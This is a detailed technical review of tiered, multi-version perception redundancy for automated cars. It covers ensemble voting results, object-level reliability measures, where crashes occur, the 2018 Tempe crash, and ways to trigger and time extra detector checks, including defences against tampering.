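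The test used half of a set of 12,630 real photographs, and the researchers repeated it with a different random split. They also tried adversarial attacks, which alter images slightly to mislead the models. The table shows the number of severity 2 mistakes. Its last column gives the results for the stronger of two attack methods at its milder setting.

| System | First split | Second split | Second split, under attack |
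|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 17 | 16 | 118 |
| Majority vote | 17 | 16 | 338 |
| Soft voting, equal weights | 14 | 15 | 66 |
| Soft voting, severity weights | 11 | 14 | 48 |

On normal images, the majority vote made as many severe mistakes as the best single model. Severity weights prevented six of the 17 severe mistakes in the first split but only two of the 16 in the second. With so few mistakes, either difference could be due to chance. In the second split, the weighted system made 28 severity 1 mistakes, compared with 25 for EfficientNetB0.

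The attack produced much larger differences. The majority vote did far worse than EfficientNetB0, probably in part because the system used the answer from AlexNet, the least accurate model, when all three disagreed. A developer should therefore choose the fallback model as carefully as the voting rule. The paper's discussion compares the voting methods under attack with AlexNet by itself, which makes them all look better than a comparison with EfficientNetB0 would.

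Severity weights suit a tiered scheme because the harm from a mistake depends on the place. Reading a speed limit of 30 as 80 is worse beside a school than on an empty road. The weights in this study are the same everywhere, but a developer could calculate a separate set for each tier. In an earlier paper, *Model Fusion*, Wu, Rubaiyat and colleagues (2018) combined three networks that predict a steering angle. Their outputs are numbers, so a weighted average is possible.

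### Measuring reliability object by object

A street image usually contains many objects, and a detector can find some and miss others. A measure that marks the whole image as wrong after one mistake leaves out most of what the versions contribute. Nagao and Machida therefore defined two measures that count objects and don't depend on a voting rule.

For each image, they list every real object and every false detection by any version. A version makes an error on an item if it misses a real object or reports a false one. The two measures are then:

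- **Cov_OD (coverage)** = 1 − the share of items on which *every* version makes an error;
- **Cer_OD (certainty)** = 1 − the share of items on which *at least one* version makes an error.

Both shares are averages over all images. Suppose an image shows a pedestrian, a cyclist and a parked car. Version A finds the pedestrian and the cyclist. Version B finds only the pedestrian and mistakes a shadow for a person. The shadow counts as a fourth item. At least one version is right about every item except the car, so coverage is 3/4. The pedestrian is the only item both get right, so certainty is 1/4. An image-level measure would give zero for both coverage and certainty, because neither version got the whole image right.

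Coverage is the upper limit given earlier for these detectors, and certainty is the corresponding lower limit. The developer's choice of rule determines where performance falls between them. In tests on 2,000 simulated images, the gap between the two limits widened with each added model. Certainty fell from 0.806 with one model to 0.700 with three and 0.628 with five. Coverage rose, but the fifth model increased it only from 0.950 to 0.956.

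High coverage did not guarantee good results after the vote. Nagao and Machida tested all 35 groups of three from seven detectors. The group with the highest coverage, 0.947, scored only about 0.56 on the standard accuracy measure under either the affirmative or the consensus rule. The best group of three under any rule scored 0.593, barely above the best single detector's 0.588. A group of four scored 0.609 when at least two models had to agree. The accuracy measure penalises false alarms as well as misses, so a group with a modest score might still miss fewer hazards.

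Nagao and Machida recommend that a developer adding a third model choose one that has low certainty when paired with each of the two existing models, because its correct detections differ from theirs. The example they give only weakly supports this advice, because the recommended model raised coverage to 0.947 and the alternative raised it to 0.941. Low certainty can also mean that the new model is poor.

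Both measures also give equal weight to a distant parked car and a child in the road. A developer of a tiered scheme would do better to calculate coverage separately for each tier, counting only objects that the car could hit.

### Broken models and difficult scenes

Researchers damaged each detector separately in the driving trials, so the faults were independent by design. Three identical copies of one model would also have outvoted a single damaged copy. One of the successful groups in the 2024 trial contained an undamaged medium-sized YOLOv5, a damaged copy of the same model and an undamaged small one. The trials therefore support redundancy against faults in memory or software, for which copies may be enough, but they are not evidence that different models correct the errors that undamaged models make.

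Natural errors often come from the scene, which is the same for every version. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute, tested five undamaged detectors on stop signs in CARLA. They varied the weather and light and partly covered some signs. Poor light, such as from fog or a low sun, affected the detectors most, and they were less reliable at greater distances.

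The detectors must recognise the sign early enough for the car to stop. By the team's formula, a car travelling at 48 km/h with a reaction time of one second needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt, so rain can nearly double this distance. Vassilev and colleagues had not trained any of the five detectors separately for this task. All five had learned from the same public set of images, which is another possible source of shared errors.

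Preliminary results in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) indicated that developers cannot assume that perception networks are independent, even when they receive different data. The paper did not test combinations as different as camera, lidar and radar.

The tasks and images used also limit how far the results apply. A sign classifier labels a picture of one sign from a fixed list. A detector has to find an unknown number of objects, some small or half hidden, and can miss one entirely. The sign tests used real photographs but an easier task, while the driving trials used the harder task but simulated images. Wen and colleagues counted only collisions between vehicles, so no trial measured how often the car would have hit a pedestrian.

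### Has anyone tested a changing number of versions?

No published closed-loop test appears to vary the number of versions with the scene. The CARLA trials support redundancy but do not test tiering. In 2024, Wen and colleagues mentioned adjusting the number of active models to reduce cost, but left it for future research.

*Energy-Efficient Autonomous Driving with Adaptive Perception and Robust Decision* (Xia, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest system, which changes which perception model runs. A small image classifier sorts traffic scenes by difficulty, and each level has a stored setting that specifies a model and how many frames per second it processes. When the classifier's confidence is low, the car uses the setting for the most difficult scenes. The system cut perception's energy use by a factor of 1.9 to 3.5, which extended the driving range by 3.9% to 8.5%. But only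 one perception model runs at a time, so no other model can outvote it, and the researchers left pedestrians and obstacles out of the problem.

*CAR-VLA* (2026) uses a single driving model and chooses its mode by the complexity and risk of the scene. The model uses a mode called Slow Thinking for complex, low-risk scenes and switches to Reflex Response in every high-risk scene. When a car is in danger, there may not be time for long reasoning. The extra models in a tiered scheme face the same time limit.

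A direct test of tiering would be fairly simple to set up. Wen's *Enhancing System Reliability via Multi-Version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation* links to the code and data for the restart trial. Researchers could adapt the code to drive the same routes with one detector, with three throughout, and with a number that varies with the scene. The detectors would have to be undamaged, and the routes hard enough that a car with one detector would have collisions, since otherwise all three setups would finish without any.

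## Are intersections where extra checks matter most?

Intersections deserve extra checks, but so do other dangerous situations. In the United States, about a quarter of road deaths and less than a fifth of pedestrian deaths happen at intersections. A developer can rank risk better by the car's speed, how far its sensors can detect objects, and who might cross its path.

### What makes a situation worth extra versions?

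The harm from missed hazards in one hour of driving depends on four quantities:

harm per hour = *h* × *m* × *e* × *s*

Here *h* is the number of hazards per hour, *m* is the chance that a single version misses one, *e* is the chance that the car fails to recover after a miss, and *s* is the harm from a collision. If extra versions catch a share *r* of the misses in time, they prevent *r* times the expected harm per hour. The calculation is per hour because the resources used to run extra versions also add up by the hour.

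Knowing that junctions are busy is not enough to rank them first for extra versions. Suppose a junction has six hazards an hour and a fast road has three, but a collision on the fast road does five times as much harm. If everything else is equal, the junction scores 6 and the fast road scores 15, so the fast road should get the extra versions. If a detector is also four times as likely to miss a hazard at the junction, the junction's score rises to 24 and it should get them instead.

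### A model with eight driving states

Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, compared perception failures at and away from intersections. Their model has eight states, defined by whether the car is at an intersection or between intersections, whether it is driving faster or slower than 15 m/s (54 km/h), and whether it has to brake for a hazard. A collision can happen only in the four braking states, and it counts as serious if the car is driving fast and minor if it is driving slowly.

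The researchers used recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads, at speeds of up to 80 km/h, to estimate how cars move between the states. They treated any braking of at least 2 m/s² as a response to a hazard, including ordinary braking for a slower car ahead.

In the first group of experiments, the car's planning was perfect as long as perception detected a hazard at once. Perception initially missed either one hazard in 1,000 or one in 10,000, then detected it a moment later, when it could be too late to avoid a collision. The researchers allowed these failures in one braking state at a time, then in all four. When the failure rate was one in 1,000 in all four states, the chance of a serious accident within 9,100 hours, about a year of non-stop driving, was 0.1%, and the chance of a minor one was 0.12%.

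Failures on free stretches caused more accidents than failures at intersections at high speed, but fewer at low speed. Popov and colleagues therefore advise developers to improve perception first for fast free driving, then for fast driving through intersections, then for slow driving through intersections, and finally for slow free driving. They suggest that separate perception channels for different conditions could help.

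The high-speed result mostly reflects how long the cars spent in each setting. The recorded cars entered the fast braking state about 3,100 times on free stretches and about 270 times at intersections, but the paper's figures imply that they also spent roughly ten times as long driving fast between intersections as through them. Per hour of fast driving, there were about 80 hazards on free stretches and 70 at intersections. A developer with a single budget for improving perception should start with free driving, where most of the hazards are. For a tiered scheme, whose extra computing adds up by the hour, the two settings are nearly equal.

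Popov and colleagues give no reason for the reversal at low speed, and it may come from how they built the model. In the recordings, cars entered the slow braking state about five times as often on free stretches as at intersections. The model ignores these counts and uses only rates, which seem to reflect how long cars waited before changing state. For example, cars that had been driving fast on a free stretch changed to slow braking on a free stretch 643 times and to slow braking at an intersection 97 times. The rates for these changes are 253 and 362 per hour, so the model makes the intersection the more likely destination. The low-speed result is therefore weak evidence for putting slow junctions in a high tier. The high-speed result is firmer because the counts also support it.

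Perception is also equally likely to fail everywhere in the model, so it cannot show whether detectors miss objects more often at junctions. The model covers only collisions between four-wheeled vehicles. A car driving at 50 km/h is "slow" in this model and can have only minor accidents, although hitting a pedestrian at that speed can be fatal.

Time to recover has little effect either. The assumed average delay before perception detects a missed hazard ranges from 0.8 seconds in fast free driving to 2.9 seconds at slow intersections, and in the first group of experiments no collision could happen during the delay. On a real road, a car at 72 km/h travels 16 metres in 0.8 seconds.

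Other experiments assumed perfect perception and let planning fail. At the higher of two assumed failure rates, the chance of a serious accident over the same period was 1.2%. When both could fail, planning failures largely determined the result. The failure rates for perception and planning are not directly comparable, but if a car's planning is unreliable, adding detectors may prevent few accidents in any tier.

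### Where do people die on the road?

Official crash statistics include the pedestrians that the model leaves out. *About Intersection Safety*, an overview by the US highway agency (FHWA), attributes about a quarter of traffic deaths and half of traffic injuries to intersections. *Pedestrians* (2026), a fact sheet from the US road safety agency (NHTSA), gives the locations of the 7,080 pedestrian deaths in 2024.

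| | At intersections | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic deaths, 2022 | 28% | 72% |
| All traffic injuries, typical year | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pedestrian deaths, 2024 | 18% | 82% |

The first two rows use a broad definition of intersection that includes driveway entrances. The 82% in the last row includes 9% in places such as roadsides, pavements and cycle lanes, some of which may have been at intersections.

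Crashes at intersections are less often fatal than crashes elsewhere. For the same number of injuries, about three times as many people die away from intersections. Speed is one likely reason. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2024 Data* (2026) puts the death rate per mile at 1.5 times as high in rural areas as in urban ones. The type of road user matters even more. By NHTSA's figures, about 10 pedestrians died for every 100 injured, compared with 1.4 among all other road users.

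Crossing paths are still dangerous. The National Safety Council's *Type of Crash* estimates that angle collisions, in which one vehicle typically hits the side of another, caused about 8,400 deaths in 2024, more than any other kind of collision between motor vehicles. But some deaths away from intersections have little to do with overlooked objects, and a second pedestrian detector would do little to prevent them. In Texas, for example, the state transport department (TxDOT) counted 1,353 deaths in 2024 in crashes where a single vehicle ran off the road, compared with 1,050 at or related to intersections.

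These figures don't include how much time drivers spend at intersections. If it were 10%, a minute at an intersection would carry about 3.5 times the risk of death of a minute elsewhere, and about twice the risk of killing a pedestrian. That would justify running extra versions at intersections. But a scheme that ran them only there would miss the places where 72% of all deaths and 82% of pedestrian deaths occur. If missed hazards followed the same pattern as deaths, and extra versions halved the misses wherever they ran, the scheme would reduce missed hazards by only 14%.

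Human crashes are an imperfect guide to a machine's mistakes because human drivers get drunk and distracted. In 2024, 43% of fatal pedestrian crashes involved alcohol use by the driver, the pedestrian or both.

### Where do automated cars crash?

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It compares its crash count with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table shows the main types of crash that injured someone.

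| Type of crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Waymo crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 0.06 |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 0.32 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 0.03 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 0.03 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 0.01 |

Collisions between vehicles at intersections are the largest group of crashes for human drivers, but they make up only 15 of Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes. An earlier study of 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), found the same 96% reduction (confidence interval 87% to 99%). Intersections that are dangerous for people are therefore not necessarily where an automated car has most of its remaining crashes.

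The figures come from Waymo and cover only surface streets. They count crashes regardless of fault, so the front-to-rear group includes crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo car. Waymo doesn't separate the miles it drove through intersections from the rest, and the pedestrian crashes could have happened at intersections or elsewhere. The figures also don't show that intersections need fewer checks, since the checks the cars already run may be why few crashes happen there.

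### A missed pedestrian away from the junction

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was straight, dry and lit, with a clear line of sight, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The car was going about 72 km/h. The nearest junction was 120 metres further on, so a map trigger set to fire 100 metres before a junction would have left the car in its lower tier. A map of past crashes would not have helped either, because the stretch had no recorded pedestrian injuries or deaths in ten years.

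The car detected the woman early but never recognised her as a pedestrian:

- **5.6 seconds before impact,** radar detected her, and the system classified her as a vehicle.
- **From 5.2 to 2.6 seconds,** the classification changed repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other", and then to "bicycle". Each change deleted the record of her movement, so the system repeatedly treated her as stationary or as travelling along the next lane.
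- **At 1.5 seconds,** the system planned to steer around her.
- **At 1.2 seconds,** it recognised that she was in the car's path. By design, it then suppressed braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms.
- **At 0.2 seconds,** it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually.

The system limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and limited how quickly it could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, or roughly two seconds of driving at its speed. It was 107 metres away when radar first detected her, but less than two seconds away by the time the system recognised the emergency.

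Extra models would have helped only if they differed in ways relevant to this crash. The system's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and another model built on the same assumption could have made the same mistake. The woman becomes visible in the forward camera's video only about two seconds before impact, so extra models relying on camera images would have had very little time to react.

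Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted a different system, automatic emergency braking, but Uber's modifications switched it off whenever the automated driving system was active. The two companies were concerned that the radars would interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably optimistic.

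The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that switching off Volvo's system had removed a layer of safety redundancy. A single crash can't show how common such failures are, but it does show that a map of junctions can miss a fatal hazard.

### Which features should define a high tier?

The most useful measure is the distance at which the car can first detect something entering its path, minus the distance it needs to stop. If a car takes one second to react and brakes at 7 m/s², it needs about 13 metres to stop from 30 km/h, 28 metres from 50 km/h and 46 metres from 70 km/h.

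Suppose a parked van hides a pedestrian until the car is 20 metres away. At 50 km/h, the car cannot stop in time however many versions it runs, so it must slow down before reaching the van. At 30 km/h, it can stop with seven metres to spare, but only if it detects the pedestrian almost immediately. Extra versions are most valuable here, because a single version has no time to correct a miss. If the car can see 100 metres ahead, a single version has many more chances to notice the pedestrian. The Tempe crash shows that it can still fail every time, so a clear view alone should not put a fast road in the lowest tier.

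Several other features should raise the tier:

- **Speed** increases both the stopping distance and the harm from a collision.
- **People on foot or on bicycles** are much more likely to die if the car hits them. The tier should rise wherever they can reach the road, not only at marked crossings.
- **Crossing paths** create more hazards and leave less time to respond. They occur at junctions, but also at driveways and wherever people cross between them.
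- **Darkness, rain and fog** can make a miss more likely, and a wet road also lengthens the stopping distance. In 2024, 76% of US pedestrian deaths happened in the dark.

By these criteria, the road in Tempe belongs in a high tier because it was dark, the car was moving fast, and people could walk onto the road. A small junction that the car crosses at 20 km/h in daylight, with a clear view in every direction, might not belong in that tier, but a junction where parked vans hide the side street would.

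The car can get some of these features from a map in advance, such as speed limits, driveways and junctions, and can tell from the time whether it is dark. It has to detect others as it drives, including parked vans and people near the kerb. A broader definition of the upper tier also means running the extra versions for longer. If the tier included every dark urban road with a speed limit above 50 km/h, a robotaxi on a night shift might spend most of its time in that tier, and switching versions off the rest of the time would save little computation.

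## How can a vehicle know in time that more checks are needed?

A vehicle can tell well in advance that it is approaching a dangerous place, but it can't reliably tell when its detector has just missed a pedestrian. Triggers based on the map or the car's speed work even when the detector fails, but they don't respond to unexpected dangers. Triggers based on the detector's output can, but only if the detector picks up some sign of the danger. A tiered scheme needs both kinds, and it has to add checks early enough to leave time for braking.

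### Why a missed pedestrian may not trigger anything

Khemani, Leri and colleagues (2026), in *RAMS*, measured how often a trigger of the second kind fails. Their controller switches between three sizes of the YOLOv8 object detector and normally moves to a smaller one when the computer is busy. After detecting a pedestrian or cyclist, it avoids the smallest model for half a second. On 1,500 street images, however, the smallest model found only 24.2% of the pedestrians and cyclists, compared with 41.2% for the middle model and 59.0% for the largest.

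Detecting one person in an image is enough to activate the safety rule, so the rule stays inactive only when the model finds nobody. This appears to have happened in 55.3% of the images that contain such people, which is the paper's "frame miss rate". The paper concludes that the rule stays inactive in 76% of these images, but 76% is the share of people missed. A real car gets many successive frames of a pedestrian and so has more chances to detect them, but an error can persist. The car in the Tempe crash detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, so a trigger that depended on recognising a pedestrian would not have fired.

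Driving models that assess their own surroundings have the same weakness. *CAR-VLA* uses one network to rate the scene's risk, choose how much to reason, and plan the path, so one oversight can affect all three. In an example from *DriveAgent-R1* (2025), the model detects a truck near an intersection, inspects that part of the image more closely, and decides to stop. If it had missed the truck, nothing would have prompted the closer inspection.

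The main types of trigger differ in the information they need and the warning they give:

| Trigger | Input | Typical warning | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map position | Map and the car's location | Several seconds | Dangers that are not on the map |
| Time to collision | Positions and speeds of detected objects | Seconds in open view, little if the object was hidden | Undetected objects |
| Model uncertainty | Confidence scores or internal signals of the detector | The current frame, with weak prediction up to about 2.5 seconds ahead | Errors that look like normal operation |
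| Disagreement | Outputs of at least two versions | None until both have processed the scene | Errors that all versions share |
| Risk score | Usually the motion of detected objects | Up to a few seconds | Undetected objects |

### Map position and speed

A map trigger compares the car's position with a list of places such as junctions and school entrances. Cho and Ko, in *Data-driven Adaptive ML-enabled Edge-cloud System Framework for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Systems*, tested one in the CARLA simulator. A simple rule-based program drove the car on most roads, and a much heavier neural network, TransFuser, took over within 50 metres of an intersection. The combination matched TransFuser's score on one set of routes but often scored lower on others. Away from intersections, the simple program handled pedestrians and obstacles poorly, and the trigger could not respond to them.

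Cho and Ko then replaced the intersection rule with one learned from 10,000 scenarios in another simulator. Across 90,000 new scenarios, this rule had a driving score of 0.788, compared with 0.769 for the heavier of two driving programs alone, and ran twice as fast. It used scenario data that included other vehicles' positions, so these results don't show how it would perform if the car's sensors missed a vehicle.

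A speed trigger needs only the car's own speed, which wheel sensors can measure. It covers fast roads without junctions, like the one in Tempe, but not slow residential streets. Both triggers can also fail if their input is wrong, for example if the map is out of date or the car's position estimate is off.

### Time to collision

Time to collision is the gap to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car driving at 50 km/h towards a stopped vehicle 42 metres ahead has a time to collision of three seconds. The trigger fires when this value falls below a threshold. The calculation is fast, but it assumes that everyone keeps the same speed and direction, so it does not flag a pedestrian standing at the kerb until they step out.

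*Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this measure with others on recorded traffic. In one rear-end collision, time to collision gave almost no warning until just before impact. Raising the threshold would give an earlier warning, but ordinary traffic would then set off the trigger more often.

### Can a detector recognise its own mistakes?

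A detector's confidence scores are a poor guide to what it has missed. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested several monitors on a lidar detector, using 6,019 frames of recorded driving. In 15% of the frames, the detector missed at least one road user in the area ahead. They measured how often a monitor gave a higher warning score to a frame with a miss than to one without. Guessing would score 0.5, but using low detector confidence as the warning scored 0.436, probably because busy scenes contain both more missed objects and more that are easy to detect.

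Their own monitor reads signals from inside the detector. It reduces each group of signals to five statistics, such as the mean and the maximum, and a small network looks for patterns in them over four frames. The best version of the monitor scored 0.704. The table shows what this would mean for a tiered scheme that added versions on every flagged frame. Its last column combines the paper's rates with the 15% share of frames that contain a miss.

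| Frames with a miss that the monitor flags | Good frames that it also flags | Share of all frames with extra versions running |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 28% |
| 80% | 50% | 55% |
| 90% | 64% | 68% |
| 95% | 76% | 79% |

Running the extra versions on a random 28% of frames would cover only 28% of the misses, so the monitor is useful at that level. To cover 95% of the misses, the extra versions would have to run 79% of the time, which would save little computation.

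Yatbaz and colleagues also trained a slightly weaker version of the monitor to predict misses in advance. It scored 0.692 for the current frame, 0.687 for 1.5 seconds ahead and 0.668 for 2.5 seconds ahead. The scores for future frames may be partly due to misses that had already begun and continued.

A monitor can also compare the detector with a separately trained model. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) compare the internal signals of the YOLOv8 detector with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and reject an image when the two don't match. On everyday photographs, the detector found 64.3% of people in all images and 84.5% in the images that the monitor accepted, though the second figure leaves out everyone in the rejected images. Among accepted images, the detector found 71.4% of people in pictures of rain, snow and fog, but only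 19.3% in cartoons.

In this design, DINO has to process every image. If a car already runs two large models on an empty road, even its lower tier requires a lot of computation, and the developer should consider using the second model as a full version.

### What if all the versions are wrong together?

Disagreement between versions is easy to measure, but a lower tier that runs only one version has no second output to compare with. The vehicle could run a second version in that tier on one frame per second. If the camera records ten frames per second, this takes about a tenth of the computation needed to run the second version on every frame. The check could reveal a miss that lasts several seconds, but it would often be too slow to catch someone who steps out close to the car.

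Even continuous comparison can't reveal an error that all versions share. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, studied this problem with panels of three language models that judged short factual claims without access to sources. Some of the claims were false because the researchers had changed a number or a name. The researchers compared how often all three models accepted the same false claim with how often this would happen if their errors were independent:

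lift = observed rate of unanimous errors ÷ (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃)

where *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the models' individual error rates. The lift was 3.1 for altered numbers and 18 for altered names.

Checking a source only when the models disagreed reduced the share of altered numbers that the panel accepted from 42.7% to 20.1%. In all the remaining cases, the three models had agreed on the wrong answer. Zhou and Lin therefore measure shared errors beforehand on claims with known answers. A panel counts as high-risk if the correlation between its models' errors is above 0.15 (a fairly weak correlation), the lift is above 1.5, and chance is unlikely to explain the overlap. Because agreement within such a panel isn't enough evidence, the same models recheck every claim that a majority accepted, this time with a trusted reference. The measurement only determines whether to use the references. Checking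 against them reduced false acceptances to zero for both numbers and names.

A vehicle developer could use labelled recordings to measure how often two detectors miss the same pedestrian. Suppose each detector misses 4% of pedestrians at night. If they failed independently, both would miss the same pedestrian 0.16% of the time. If both miss the same pedestrian 0.8% of the time, the lift is 5, meaning they fail together five times as often as independent detectors would. At night, the car should then also use a detector with a different sensor, even when the first two both report an empty road.

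No sensor is as dependable as the references in that experiment, though. When Zhou and Lin used a basic search tool to find references for scientific claims, the panel still accepted only about 2% of false claims, down from 21%. But its acceptance of true claims also fell, from 59.5% to about 30%. For a car, the equivalent would be frequent braking on a clear road. Measurements of shared misses also go out of date. When the researchers changed the type of false claim, a panel that had passed the initial check accepted up to 43% of the new ones. A developer would need to repeat the measurements after changing a model or bringing the cars to a new city.

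### Scores that combine several signs of danger

A risk score combines several measures into one number. Xiong and colleagues multiply an estimate of where a driver is likely to meet danger by an estimate of how severe a collision there would be. They train a network to predict this score from recent vehicle movements. On recorded intersection traffic, it ranked a dangerous scene above a safe one 79.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the best older measure. In the rear-end collision mentioned above, the score rose steadily for about three seconds before impact.

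This method was built to find dangerous scenes in recorded data, where the positions of vehicles are already known. In a moving car, it would depend on the detector to supply those positions.

Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, calculate a score while the car is driving. They combine three warning signs: a difference between the planned and actual path, a short time to collision, and unusual lidar readings. Each has a value *r* between 0 and 1 and a weight *w*:

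risk = 1 − (1 − *w*₁*r*₁)(1 − *w*₂*r*₂)(1 − *w*₃*r*₃)

The weights are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the system responds when the total exceeds 0.3. It blends in safer steering or braking instead of adding models, but the same score could be used to decide when to add them. In simulation, the full system successfully completed 85% of test drives, compared with 67% without time to collision and 83% without the lidar sign.

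The formula is meant to let one strong warning raise the alarm, but the chosen weights prevent this for two of the three signs. At its maximum value of 1, the lidar sign alone brings the total to 0.3, which does not exceed the threshold. Time to collision can exceed the threshold alone, but only when its value, e^(−*T*/*τ*), is above 0.75. Here *T* is the time to collision and *τ* is a time scale the developer sets. If *τ* were three seconds, *T* would have to fall below 0.9 seconds, when a car at 50 km/h can no longer stop. A tiered scheme should therefore give each warning sign its own threshold as well as using the combined score.

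### Which perception failures matter?

Cars make many perception errors that have no effect on their path, such as missing a vehicle parked on a side street. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, developed an early method to pick out the errors that matter. It works in four steps:

1. A separate monitor reports a likely error, for example because radar detects an obstacle that the camera missed.
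2. The system builds an alternative scene in which the error is corrected.
3. It predicts how traffic could move in both scenes and calculates the danger to the car's planned path.
4. It raises an alarm if the alternative scene is very likely to be more dangerous.

For the last step, let *A* be the danger in the scene as the car perceives it and *B* the danger in the alternative scene. The method estimates

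risk = P(*B* > *θ* | *A* ≤ *θ*)

where *θ* is a high but still normal level of danger in the perceived scene, such as its 99th percentile. The result is the chance that the alternative scene exceeds this level when the perceived scene does not. The alarm sounds if the risk is above 0.9 even at the low end of its estimated range.

Antonante and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated scenarios, 24 of which led to a collision. It warned of 22 of the collisions and gave five false alarms in the other 76 scenarios. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed collisions and false alarms, was 0.86, compared with 0.43 for the best alternative. Warnings came a median of 3.03 seconds and an average of 4.72 seconds before the collision. The calculation took 0.29 seconds on average.

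These results assume that the first step works. The researchers created the errors themselves and built the alternative scenes from the true scene with small random changes. The method can therefore help a tiered system decide which known conflicts between sensors deserve more computation, but it can't find a pedestrian that every sensor missed.

### Switching without losing time

Loading a model into memory takes time, so the extra versions should already be loaded. Khemani and colleagues kept all three of their detectors loaded, which took 250 to 350 megabytes on a small computer with eight gigabytes of memory. Larger models need more, but a car that uses tiered redundancy must have that memory anyway.

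A newly started version also has no tracking history, so it needs several frames to connect its detections and estimate how fast an object is moving. The system could copy the history from the version already running, but that history would not include a pedestrian whom that version missed. It is safer to store the last second of sensor data and have the new version process it quickly, which requires a short burst of extra computation.

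The conditions for entering and leaving the upper tier should differ, or the system may switch back and forth when the risk is close to the threshold. With a score from 0 to 1, for example, the car could move up as soon as the score reaches 0.3 and move down only after it has stayed below 0.2 for three seconds. Khemani and colleagues' controller waits for three matching readings before switching in either direction, which takes 0.3 seconds. That delay is reasonable for responding to changes in the computer's workload, but a car responding to danger should move to the upper tier immediately.

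Huang and colleagues use a more careful handover between driving components. A specialised routine, such as one for merging into traffic, first checks that the main driving model is ready to take over. The model then drives in a monitored trial, during which the routine remains responsible and can resume control. A tiered car could similarly check, before switching versions off, that the remaining version is tracking every object the others have found.

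Extra versions are of little use if their outputs arrive late. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a simulated car completed 92% to 100% of its routes with up to 100 milliseconds of added delay, but at most about 8% with 200 milliseconds. *LAVQA* (2025) reports that in a merging scenario, the system first recognised a collision risk 0.48 seconds later when there was a 400-millisecond delay. In two other scenarios, the system did not recognise a high risk before impact when the delay was 300 milliseconds or more.

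In these tests, the delay affected the car's only source of information. A tiered car can avoid the worst effects if its first version keeps running on time and can brake without waiting for the others. The voter also needs a deadline and a rule for missing answers. If one of three versions is late and the system still requires two votes, both remaining versions must detect the hazard, which makes a miss more likely. It would be safer to let either one slow the car until the third responds.

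### Approaching a junction at 50 km/h

A car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres per second. The following timeline assumes that the extra versions are already loaded, give their first output after 0.2 seconds and need another 0.5 seconds to build up tracks. It also assumes that voting, planning and building up brake pressure take one second, and that the car then brakes at 7 m/s².

| Distance to the crossing | Time left at constant speed | What happens |
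|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 7.2 s | The map trigger fires |
| 97 m | 7.0 s | The extra versions give their first output |
| 90 m | 6.5 s | Their tracks are steady, and the upper tier's voting rule takes effect |
| 38 m | 2.7 s | Last chance to decide on a moderate stop, at 4 m/s² |
| 28 m | 2.0 s | Last chance to decide on an emergency stop |

The extra versions are ready 4.5 seconds before the last chance for an emergency stop. If the system first had to spend three seconds loading them, only 1.5 seconds would remain.

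Now suppose the trigger depends on detecting a pedestrian and fires 40 metres before the crossing. The extra versions are ready at 30 metres, with 0.2 seconds to spare. If the trigger also waits 0.3 seconds for confirmation, they are ready at 26 metres, which is too late for a full stop, though they could still reduce the impact speed.

The minimum trigger distance is

*d* = *v*(*t*ₛ + *t*ᵣ) + *v*² / 2*a*

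where *v* is the car's speed, *t*ₛ the time needed to switch tiers, *t*ᵣ the reaction time and *a* the braking rate. With the values above, this is 37 metres at 50 km/h and 60 metres at 70 km/h. Cho and Ko's fixed distance of 50 metres would therefore be enough at the lower speed but not at the higher one. The trigger distance should therefore increase with speed and on wet roads.

### Could an attacker interfere with the trigger?

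An attacker could try to keep the car in its lower tier by falsifying its position or hiding an object from its sensors. Alternatively, an attacker could create so many apparent hazards that the computer overloads and all versions respond late. When Khemani and colleagues fully loaded a laptop's processor, the average response time rose to 916 milliseconds, and one response in 20 took more than about 2.3 seconds. Their controller also chooses smaller models as the workload rises, so an attacker who added work would push the car towards its weakest detector.

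To guard against suppression, the system should use several triggers with separate inputs and let any one of them raise the tier. It should also treat a missing or implausible input as a reason to move up, and compare the reported position with the distance and direction the car has travelled. A developer can guard against overload by reserving computing time for every version in the upper tier and making the car slow down if answers miss their deadline.

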